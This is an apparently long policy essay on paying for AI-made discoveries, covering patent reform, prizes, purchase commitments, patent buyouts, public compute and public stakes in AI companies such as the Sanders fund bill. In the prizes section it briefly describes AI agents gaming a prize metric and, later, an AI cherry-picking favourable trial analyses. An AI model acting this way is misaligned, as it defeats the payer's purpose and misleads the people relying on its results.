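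Owner filing would make it safer for companies to be open about using AI, and it would lead them to publish some processes they would otherwise keep secret. They would still have no duty to explain how they searched for an invention. Owner filing is also the proposal most likely to concentrate ownership, because whoever ran the most machines could file the most patents, subject only to fees and the obviousness test. Somebody would also have to decide who initially owned an invention. If that depended on the contract between an AI company and its customer, an AI company with few competitors could use the contract to give itself a share.

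Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, argues that patent law has a gap for "inventions without an inventor" and proposes a new category, the "emergent invention", with its own rules on scope and ownership. One natural version would be a right much shorter than a patent's 20 years. To persuade companies to publish an invention rather than keep it secret, the right would have to last at least about as long as the secret would have. If rivals would need three years to find a process, a sensible company would not publish it in return for two years of exclusivity, but might for four. The public would then get the description immediately and wait one extra year to use it freely. The right could get shorter as AI made rediscovery faster.

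A short right would limit how much any one company could control, but it would be too short for a drug that needs twelve years of sales to recover the cost of its trials. The harder problem is that applicants who wanted the 20 years of an ordinary patent would leave the AI out of their applications, much as applicants reworded their business-method patents to avoid a second review. Disclosure could then be worse than it is now.

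Rai would instead raise the standard of proof that an invention works. At present an invention usually passes if it has some real use and doesn't contradict known science, as a perpetual motion machine would. Rai wants applicants to give a skilled reader good reason to believe the invention works, through tests, analysis or an account of a sound method of discovery. There is a precedent from the 1990s, when machines began sequencing genes on a large scale and applicants sought patents on gene fragments whose function they barely understood. The USPTO announced in 1999 that it would reject such speculative applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the policy in 2005.

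Applicants who disclosed their use of AI and showed enough human involvement would also get some protection against later challenges over inventorship. Rai thinks the two-page account of methods in the rentosertib paper, together with the laboratory tests in the patent, could be enough to qualify. This is the only one of the four proposals that gives companies a reason to publish how they used AI.

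If a basic laboratory test costs $5,000, supporting claims to the 10,000 molecules in the earlier example would cost $50 million, however cheaply a model had generated them. This would also burden small companies, which often need a first patent to raise the money for tests. Rai responds that they could rely on a good account of their method, or on public models for predicting toxicity like those the FDA is developing. But examiners have little time to check such evidence. The protection over inventorship also wouldn't cover an invention with no human contribution, which would still have no owner.

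Of the four options, Rai's standard looks best for inventions with some human input, and the public domain looks best for ownerless products that need little development. A short right might be worth trying for manufacturing processes if applicants could get it without saying who or what invented the process. An ownerless drug could still receive the FDA's five years of exclusivity, which don't depend on a patent.

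## Paying for discoveries without exclusive rights

P5 is the premise that no other way of paying for discoveries works as well as exclusive rights. It could be false because the alternatives work well or because patents work badly.

### The case against patents

Boldrin and Levine write in *The Case against Patents* (2013) that there is no empirical evidence that patents increase innovation or productivity, unless we measure productivity by counting patents. They accept that a patent can make a single invention more profitable, but inventors also have to pay to use each other's patents. Suppose a company would earn $30 million from a new phone chip without patents, and $50 million if it could patent the chip. If it also had to buy $25 million of licences from other patent owners, it would be better off without the patent system. They think a well-designed system could still help at a particular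 time and place, but that political pressure makes real systems worse as they age.

In one example of the harm, Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, paid a company called NTP $613 million for a licence. A court later invalidated NTP's patent, but NTP kept the money, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2013). Boldrin and Levine would prefer to abolish patents or, failing that, to grant fewer and shorter ones.

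The BlackBerry case supports examining patents more carefully, but it is little evidence about valid ones. The lack of evidence that patents work also counts less against them than it seems to, because national reforms are a poor test of patents that earn money worldwide. Mansfield's survey and Barnett's figures suggest that drug research and small companies would suffer most without patents. Boldrin and Levine have suggested that the public could pay for the later stages of clinical trials of drugs, so even they don't expect competition alone to pay for everything. Much therefore depends on how well public funding would work.

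### Grants and public laboratories

A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A public laboratory works much the same way, except that the government also employs the researchers. Either way, the funder can require that everyone be allowed to use the results from the first day. The funder has to judge which projects are promising and what they should cost, though the researchers usually know more about both.

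Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, points out that a funder who pays for inputs can't easily stop researchers from slacking or working on questions of purely scientific interest. Kremer cites studies in which privately financed research earned much higher returns than publicly financed research. In the most extreme study, the return on government research was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is probably too pessimistic, because productivity figures leave out much of the benefit of research on defence and health, and companies use the results of basic research without paying for it.

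Automation makes slacking much less of a problem. A public body could buy compute, direct it at a chosen problem without recruiting anyone, and keep a record of what every agent did. It could also revive something like the aircraft contests Hitch admired, since giving the same problem to three companies' models costs far less than building three prototypes.

The public body would still have to choose the problems, which matters more when each attempt costs more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that OpenAI used $100 to $1,000 of compute on each of the mathematical results it released in October 2026. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems. At $1,000 an attempt, a government could try all of them for $4 million and would hardly need to choose. In the earlier drug example, one trial programme costs $45 million, so testing 4,000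 drugs would cost $180 billion. A health ministry with unlimited free ideas would need to be at least as good at picking the right ones as it is today, and probably better, because it would have more bad ideas to reject.

### Prizes

The sponsor of a prize pays only for a result, so it doesn't have to know who is likely to succeed or watch how they work. But it has to describe the result in advance, decide what it is worth, and keep its promise to pay. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. John Harrison's fourth timekeeper did very well on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, but officials demanded further tests, and Harrison was 80 when Parliament made the last payment in 1773. Kremer uses the case to show that a sponsor may be tempted to underpay once the invention exists, though he notes that some people have more sympathy for the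 officials.

A prize can also set the wrong target. In the 1990s the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, take less than 20 minutes, survive six months of storage in the tropics and cost less than 25 cents to make. Health workers with only primary education had to be able to learn it in two hours. A test that was 98% accurate and cost ten cents might have saved more lives, but it would not have qualified. Kremer suggested that if nobody met the conditions by the deadline in 1999, the foundation could use the money to buy part of the patent on a test that came close.

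The Ansari X Prize is a more successful example. It offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed spacecraft above 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, and a team won it in 2004. The competitors spent about $100 million between them, and the winner alone spent more than twice the prize money. The sponsor got a lot of research for its money, mainly because the teams' backers also wanted publicity or a future business. A prize for an obscure industrial catalyst would probably have to cover much more of the cost.

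AI makes loosely written targets riskier for sponsors. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding ways to earn a reward without achieving its purpose. If a sponsor judged diagnostic tests on a published set of 1,000 blood samples, an AI system might design a test that detected how the laboratory had stored the infected samples rather than the infection itself. The sponsor could guard against this by judging entries on samples it had kept secret. Prizes are unusually practical in mathematics because software can check a proof at almost no cost, but Leech and colleagues note that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

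### Purchase commitments

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a stated price. The buyer has to know what people need and roughly what it costs to supply, but not which scientific approach will work. The seller can even keep its patent, as long as the contract limits the price.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had to accept a long-term price of no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already late in development when the donors made their commitment.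 The scheme is therefore better evidence that a commitment can get factories built and vaccines delivered than that it can produce discoveries.

In July 2020 the US government promised Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators allowed its use, which they did that December. Other governments also wanted the vaccine, so we can't tell how much this promise contributed to its development.

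Setting the price is the hard part, and AI makes it harder by making costs less predictable. Suppose a health ministry promises to buy 20 million courses of a new drug at $10 above production cost. The extra $200 million would cover the earlier drug's $2 million of discovery and $180 million of trials. If AI then doubles the success rate of trials, the total cost falls to $92 million and the ministry overpays by $108 million. But if the ministry had counted on that improvement and offered only $5 above production cost, and the improvement had not come, no company would have developed the drug. The ministry could offer less for projects that start later, but if it cut the price for projects already under way, companies would stop believing its promises.

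### Kremer's patent auction

In a patent buyout, a government or fund buys a patent and then lets everyone use the invention. In 1839 the French government bought the rights to Louis Daguerre's photographic process for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Daguerre and 4,000 for his partner. It made the process free everywhere except England, and within months translators had put Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages. South Carolina bought the state rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802, but the next year it stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had him arrested. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804.

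Nobody had a reliable way of setting a fair price in either case. Kremer proposes to get one from companies that might want the patent themselves. With made-up numbers, the steps are:

1. The owner of a drug patent asks for an auction, and other companies submit sealed bids. The three highest are $200 million, $190 million and $160 million.
2. The government estimates the patent's value from the third-highest bid. If the highest bid in past auctions has typically been 1.25 times the third-highest, the estimate is $200 million.
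3. The government multiplies the estimate by a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. Kremer suggests a markup of at least two, which gives an offer of $400 million.
4. The owner accepts or refuses. An owner who refuses keeps an ordinary patent.
5. If the owner accepts, the government holds a lottery. Nine times out of ten, it lets everyone make the drug. One time in ten, it sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid, $190 million. The owner gets $400 million either way.

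The lottery gives companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government never sold a patent, they could bid anything at no risk. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so it gains nothing by bidding below its own estimate. After allowing for the occasional sale, the government spends an average of $381 million per patent.

An owner can exploit the auction by bribing companies to bid too much. The price depends on the third-highest bid, so the owner needs three accomplices. If each bids $320 million, the third-highest bid will be at least that much.

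| | Honest bids | Three bribed bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Third-highest bid | $160 million | $320 million |
| Estimated value of the patent | $200 million | $400 million |
| Offer to the owner | $400 million | $800 million |
| Winning bidder's loss if the patent is sold | None | $120 million |

The owner gains $400 million. The winning bidder loses $120 million if it has to buy the patent, but the chance of that is one in ten, so its average loss is $12 million, which the owner can easily reimburse. More frequent sales would not solve the problem, because even a certain loss of $120 million is much less than $400 million.

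Kremer would therefore let the government respond to suspected cheating by cutting its offer to the owner and making the bidder buy the patent at its own bid. He would also reward whistle-blowers and cap the price at some multiple of the drug's actual sales. These measures make cheating riskier, but they give officials some of the discretion that the auction was meant to remove. Kremer thinks a little collusion would be tolerable, because the government could offer a lower markup to offset it. If the ideal markup were three and collusion added 50% to prices, the government could offer a markup of two.

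A more serious problem for automated research is that the auction bases the price on what a patent is worth, however little the invention cost. Suppose AI finds a battery additive for $2 million, it needs no further development, and the patent is worth $200 million. With the markup, the government would pay $400 million for an invention the company would have made for a tiny fraction of that amount. Buyers would benefit from lower prices, which would remove a loss of about $100 million if, as assumed earlier, that loss is half the profit. But if every dollar of tax costs the economy 20 cents in lost activity, raising the $400 million costs $80 million, though economists disagree about whether to count this cost. Without the markup, the tax would cost $40 million, so the markup is worth paying only if it brings in inventions that would not otherwise exist.

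Buyouts therefore suit expensive drugs better than cheap inventions. Kremer also recommends starting with drugs, because they are mostly easy to copy and because trials give bidders a good idea of what they are bidding on. After a buyout, nobody would have a reason to test the drug for new uses, as happened with metformin, so a health ministry would have to pay for those trials separately. A government can't buy out an ownerless drug, because there is no patent to auction.

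### Estimating a discovery's value with AI

All of these payers would benefit from better estimates. AI could predict how many patients a drug would help, or make valuing a patent cheap enough for fifty companies to do it instead of five, which would make bribery harder. But if most of the bidders used the same model, its mistakes would affect all their bids, and the third-highest bid would no longer be much of a check on the highest.

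Companies claiming rewards will have AI too, and could use it to search for analyses that make their products look better. Suppose a government pays for each year of healthy life that a drug adds, as estimated from a trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one analysis. If a company had an AI system try 20 independent analyses and reported only the best, that chance would rise to 64%. Analyses of the same trial overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but AI makes it easy to try hundreds. Regulators already deal with this problem by making companies choose their main analysis before the trial starts. A payer could do the same, and also hold back part of the money until ordinary patients had used the drug for several years. The additional data would make the estimate more accurate, but the delay would be hard on small companies that need cash immediately.

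### Theorems as a test case

Nobody can patent a theorem, so recent AI mathematics shows what companies will discover and give away without exclusive rights. In September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, it announced the release of results on 372 problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of them. If its failed attempts cost as much as its successful ones, each of the 372 results cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

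Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic published its own disproof the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. So although neither company could own the discovery, both paid for it, much as rivals in a patent race do.

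Customers and investors had already paid for the models. The extra cost of the theorems was tiny, and in return the companies got publicity and a hard test of their models. Testing appears to have been an important motive. Сизов (2026) reports in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* that the mathematicians who advise on these releases had first asked AI companies to stop testing their models on hard mathematical problems, but that OpenAI's announcement showed that the company still does.

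Reputation is an unreliable incentive for research. It rewards work on famous problems more than work on useful ones, and the four-hundredth theorem attracts less attention than the first. Publishing results can also bring criticism, as when mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over ten results it released in August (Howlett, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Publicity rewards the announcement more than the work that follows. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Universities presumably pay most of those experts' salaries, so these free theorems still depend on public money.

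AI companies might well publish promising drug molecules for the same reasons, but publicity is unlikely to pay for the trials. *Agentic Economies* cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, including the cost of capital. The same sum would pay for more than 230,000 mathematical results, even at $11,000 each. New materials fall somewhere between drugs and mathematics, since AI can predict millions of crystal structures cheaply but a laboratory still has to make and test them.

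Discoveries differ in whether they can be sold, as well as in cost. OpenAI could not have sold its theorems, so it gave up little by publishing them. A company that found a much better battery material could sell it, and Altman has already suggested taking royalties on drugs. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI companies will make some discoveries without exclusive rights, but they give little reason to expect that these companies will give away discoveries they could own.

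### Public compute and who owns the results

The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, is probably the largest current attempt to give scientists public compute. It is meant to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. It also directs officials to set up joint funding programmes or prize competitions.

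The US Genesis Mission is a $5 billion programme, according to Washenko (2026) in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. It had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that one call for proposals offered $293 million and that companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards. Eleven technology companies have also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia. The pledge is more than eight times the size of the call, though the credits probably cost the companies less to provide than their stated value. A government that relies on donated compute may find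 it harder to switch suppliers.

Even generous public compute uses money that could be spent elsewhere. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office has diverted other research funds to it.

The public pays for much of this research but generally won't own the inventions. Under the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), award recipients may keep full title to any invention. The government gets a permanent free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. That could let a military hospital obtain a new drug cheaply, but a patient at an ordinary hospital would still pay the patent owner's price.

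The government also keeps "march-in" rights, which let it license an invention to someone else if the owner fails to develop it or to meet health and safety needs. US agencies have had these rights over federally funded inventions since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, but they did not use them in the first four decades. Owners also generally have to make their products in the United States and can lose their patents if they don't.

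The rules on data have two versions. In the open version, the government can do what it likes with all the data it receives. In the proprietary version, the recipient can keep new datasets and models confidential for an agreed number of years. Without permission, it can't transfer rights to foreign-controlled companies for two years after the project, but it may license the results to the whole world free of charge at any time.

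The White House order called for a clear policy on who owns "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". The sample agreements use the standard patent terms for federally funded research, which require a report naming the inventors. If an invention had no owner, the recipient would have no patent to keep, so whether anyone else could use the invention would depend largely on whether the data were open or proprietary.

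Letting recipients keep patents makes sense for a drug that still needs $180 million of trials, for the same reason Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act. It makes much less sense for software or a manufacturing method that companies could adopt immediately. Taxpayers would pay for the compute and then pay again through higher prices. The Department of Energy could avoid this by requiring a free public licence unless the recipient showed that the invention needed expensive development.

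## Public stakes in AI companies and their income

A government can let everyone use a discovery through a free public licence, or it can leave the patent in force and take a share of the owner's income. In the earlier example, the patent earns $20 million a year, and its high price also costs society $10 million a year by shutting out some buyers. If a public fund owned half the company, it would collect $10 million a year, but buyers would pay the same price and the loss to society would remain. With a free licence, buyers would save the $20 million and that loss would disappear, but the company would earn nothing from its research.

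Sharing income therefore does not lower high prices. Its advantage is that it also covers AI companies' income from selling access to their models, which changes to patent law would barely affect.

### Who controls the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of spreading income once machines can do nearly all work. It sorts the proposals by how much control each would give citizens over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce the income.

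| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
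| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines of their own | They can shut the machines down |

Control matters if people doubt that the payments will last. Workers can strike, which gives governments and employers a reason to look after them, but people whose labour nobody needs cannot make that threat. A kill switch would restore their leverage, though Trammell and Ho discuss that option mainly to show where the idea leads. They also think the worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly.

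The government could also pay everyone in cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little, a few very large owners could become a danger to everyone else, and a big fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't.

Their comparison leaves out how the state raises the money, but P6 depends on it. A government could finance the same fund with a tax that barely affects investment or with one that stops it.

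### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would require every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of each class of the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing a 10% owner's stake to 5%. The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as AI models, so it would reach much of the supply chain where the rents from compute may end up. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days.

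Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The bill would require the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and would let the directors they appoint put these goals ahead of profit.

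Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and the fund would get only half of any dividends. To cover the payments from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill, as Munis (2026) points out in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, each American would get about $206.

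As Sanders says, the public can't lose money on shares it never paid for, but the payments it receives would fall if the shares lost value. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it and, according to Roll Call (2026), was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

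### When investors expect another levy

A tax on pure rent doesn't reduce supply, but a tax on quasi-rent can, and a levy on existing shares falls on both. Existing data centres would keep running, so the damage to supply depends on how investors expect future ones to be treated.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and investors expect it to return $130 million. A 20% chance of another 50% levy lowers the expected return to $117 million, so they still invest. A 50% chance lowers it to $97.5 million, which is less than the project costs, so they don't. The project stops being worthwhile when the chance reaches about 46%. A government that has just taken half of an industry would find it hard to persuade investors that another levy is unlikely, particularly as one Congress can't prevent the next from passing one.

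Under the Sanders bill, investors would know in advance that the tax would continue. His office calls it one-time, but the bill's text also applies it to shares that a company issues later, including shares for employees. For every share the company sold to an investor, it would have to give another to the fund.

This could discourage a lot of investment. Suppose that after the first levy a company is worth $100 billion, of which private shareholders own half. It sells new shares to pay for a data centre that costs $10 billion and is worth $15 billion. The company is now worth $115 billion, and private shareholders, including the new investors, still own half of it, or $57.5 billion. The new investors' shares must be worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the original private shareholders with $47.5 billion, less than the $50 billion they started with. They gain only if the data centre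 is worth more than $20 billion, twice what it cost.

The same data centre would be worth building if the company paid for it out of profits or by borrowing, because the fund would then bear half the cost as well as receive half the benefit. The bill would therefore do the most harm to companies that rely on selling shares, including the leading AI developers. Congress could fix this by making the fund pay for its later shares, though that would leave the fund less cash to give to the public.

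New companies would face the levy as soon as their AI sales passed $200 million. If a start-up was worth $4 billion just before crossing that threshold, its owners' stake would fall to $2 billion just after. To avoid this, they might split the business up or stop expanding it. Investors would also allow for the levy when they first put money in, since they would still bear the full loss on start-ups that failed. This would make marginal projects unattractive, though a venture expected to return ten times its cost would still be worth funding.

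### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would make long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the proposal leaves open where the fund would get its money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

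Gardels also mentions Sam Altman's earlier idea of taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept the shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years, so in the long run this tax is closer to the Sanders bill than it sounds. Investors would at least know the terms in advance. But the tax takes the same percentage of a company's value however well the company does. It would take half of a yearly return of 5% of the company's value, but only an eighth of a 20% return. It is therefore hardest on the marginal projects that a government should most want to protect.

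OpenAI later discussed a much smaller offer with the government. The company may give the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion based on the company's funding round in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Divided equally, that is about $125 for each American, and a yearly payout of 5% of that would be about $6. OpenAI wants other AI companies to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the yearly payout would be about $100 per person.

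In July, a person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Free Press Journal reports that the stake could be between 1% and 5% and that OpenAI would donate the shares.

A gift of this size would hardly affect investment. Investors in the earlier project would expect $123.5 million instead of $130 million, and would still go ahead. The gift is also too small to change the distribution of income much. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that people who offer 5% may be hoping to buy off the public. Altman has met Sanders and agrees that the public should own part of AI companies, but would not support a 50% stake.

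### Stakes the government has bought

President Trump said in June 2026 that the American public could become "a partner with the companies", according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The administration seems divided over how to arrange this. Munis writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Bessent's plan is closer to what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital.

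The US government already owns shares in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Its holdings include 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and 15% of MP Materials, which, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, operates the only US rare earth mine. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares.

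Buying shares discourages investment much less than taking them. If the government paid half the cost of the $100 million project and took half the return, private investors would put in $50 million and expect $65 million back. But according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government has often taken its stake in exchange for money that was originally supposed to come without that condition. A company that had counted on a free $50 million grant would see its expected profit fall from $80 million to $15 million. It might still go ahead with the project, but other companies would learn not to rely on promised grants.

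Intel's shares rose by nearly 400% in the year after the government bought a stake. Chip shares in general also rose, so this doesn't show that the government is good at choosing companies or that its ownership helped.

In late August, Zuckerman was still discussing a national AI fund as a proposal in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Economists on the left and right have warned that the US government would have to borrow to finance one because it runs a deficit. That is a good objection to buying shares, but it doesn't apply to shares that companies donate or pay as tax.

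### The windfall clause

AI companies could also promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this "windfall clause" in a 2020 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A company that signed one would have to give away part of any profits above a set level, such as 1% of the world's total output, which is more than $1 trillion a year and far more than any company has ever earned.

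Suppose a company promises 20% of its profits above $1 trillion. It would owe nothing if it earned $100 billion, and a tenth of its profit, or $200 billion, if it earned $2 trillion. Few marginal projects depend on the chance of earning a trillion dollars, so the promise should discourage very little research. Investors would also know about it before they invested.

The clause has two main weaknesses. Investors may prefer a rival that hasn't signed, just as they could prefer a rival to OpenAI when it capped their returns. The clause would also raise nothing if ten companies earned $500 billion each, or $5 trillion in total, whereas a tax could apply to all ten.

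### When AI income could pay for large transfers

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to pay for transfers worth 11% of US national income. Transfers of that size would give every adult $12,000 a year, roughly twelve times the payment that Sanders's office describes.

In the model, machines can do 42% of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest. AI makes the machines γ times as productive at their tasks as automation was before AI. The government collects a share Θ of the resulting capital income, after operating and compliance costs use up a share c. If the transfer is a share b of national income, the lowest productivity that can pay for it is:

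γ* = [b / (Θ(1 − c)M)]^0.66

M stands for the parts of the model that describe how much work machines do and how much capital the economy has. Nayebi assumes that costs use up 60% of AI income, which gives these thresholds:

| Share the government collects | Required productivity, compared with automation before AI |
|---|---|
| 9%, the federal corporate tax rate in the United Arab Emirates | 7.7 times |
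| 14.5%, the effective federal corporate tax rate in the United States | 5.6 times |
| 33% | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 1.6 times |

Increasing the government's share from 14.5% to 33% lowers the threshold more than increasing it from 33% to 100%. The threshold is also much lower for smaller transfers. To pay out 5% of national income, AI would have to be 3.3 times as productive at the current US share, or 1.9 times at a one-third share. The costs are very uncertain, and varying them within a plausible range moves the 5.6 figure to between 4.8 and 7.6.

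Nayebi calls all of this income AI rents, but it includes quasi-rent. The model also assumes that the country always saves and invests 22% of its income, so in the model the government could take all of the AI income without discouraging investment. The formula implies that halving the saving rate would lower the 5.6 to about 4.4. Machines would be scarcer, so capital would earn a larger share of a smaller economy, and the transfer is only a percentage of that smaller economy. The model can therefore help estimate how much money might be available, but not how much a government should take.

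The levy example fills in some of what is missing. A higher share discourages investment more, and each further increase lowers the threshold by less. Together, these effects make a reasonable case for a moderate share, although neither calculation shows that one third is the right number.

In the model, a transfer is also easier to pay for if a few companies dominate the market, because they make larger profits that the government can tax. Nayebi is careful not to recommend such dominance. If competition drives down the price of AI, as it has so far, users get much of the benefit directly. A public fund could then perform badly even though nearly everyone in the country was better off.

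### A state that profits from the companies it regulates

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but disagree with his method. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to weaken regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it is a bad idea. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would double too, and its managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly argues in The Financial Express that the government would concentrate on making its investment pay off.

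Taxes create a weaker version of the same conflict. Suppose a safety rule would reduce an AI company's yearly profit by $10 billion. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the government would lose $2.1 billion. If a public fund also owned half the company, the fund would lose half of the remaining $7.9 billion, bringing the total public loss to about $6 billion.

A stake in only one company adds another problem, because the government would gain if that company beat its rivals. When news of the 5% offer appeared, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. An official who owned OpenAI shares would have had to stay out of that decision, but a government that owned them would still have to regulate the company. Equal stakes in every leading company would remove the reason to favour one of them, though the government might still protect them all from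 newcomers.

The Sanders bill has fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules. Commissioners couldn't own shares in the companies, or work for them for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes, and they couldn't use the fund to bail a company out or to coordinate competitors. These rules should help prevent corruption, but they don't address Schneier and Nathan Sanders's worry about what the government would do to protect the public's own money. A family of four that received $4,000 a year from AI companies might well oppose a rule that cut the payment in half. Giving people their own shares wouldn't help, because they would have the same interest in the share price.

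A more diversified fund would help. If an AI company raised its prices by $10 billion and other businesses paid the increase, a fund that owned only the AI company would gain, while a fund that owned equal shares of them all would gain nothing. OpenAI's proposal to invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it has this advantage, but it would give the public less influence over AI companies.

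Schneier and Nathan Sanders support their argument with the example of Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say the fund hasn't made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. But Norway also earns a great deal from its own oil fields, so it might have been just as cautious about climate policy without the fund's stakes.

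They would rather tax AI companies, for example on the energy data centres use or the tokens models process, and have public institutions build AI models that compete with private ones. Switzerland has built one, called Apertus, which they acknowledge doesn't seriously compete with the leading models on performance. A public model could limit prices without giving the government any interest in private profits, but it would need to be good enough for people to switch to it.

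Companies owe taxes on tokens and energy whether or not they make a profit, so these taxes can stop marginal projects. A tax on profits after companies have deducted all their investment costs would be much less likely to do so. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 4% of a $25 price. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, as the cost of a given level of performance has been doing, the same tax would be 52% of the new price. Critics also point out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could count fewer of them (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*).

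### Companies that leave and people abroad

Some policy analysts told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies abroad. Trammell and Ho say public ownership has an advantage if a company moves, because a shareholder still receives dividends, while a government that relies on taxes may not be able to collect them. The bill would also treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as American, such as those still run mainly from the United States.

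These are good answers for existing companies, but not for future ones. A founder could start the next company in Toronto, and investors who had just lost half their shares would have a good reason to finance it. The bill's definition covers any corporation, but US officials would struggle to make a Canadian one issue shares to them. The risk of companies starting abroad is smaller with a 5% stake than with a 50% levy, and smaller still if several countries agree on similar terms.

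The bill would also pay only people in the United States, even though it states that AI gets its value from humanity's collective intelligence. If contributing to the training data gives someone a claim to payment, a Nigerian novelist has as strong a claim as an American one.

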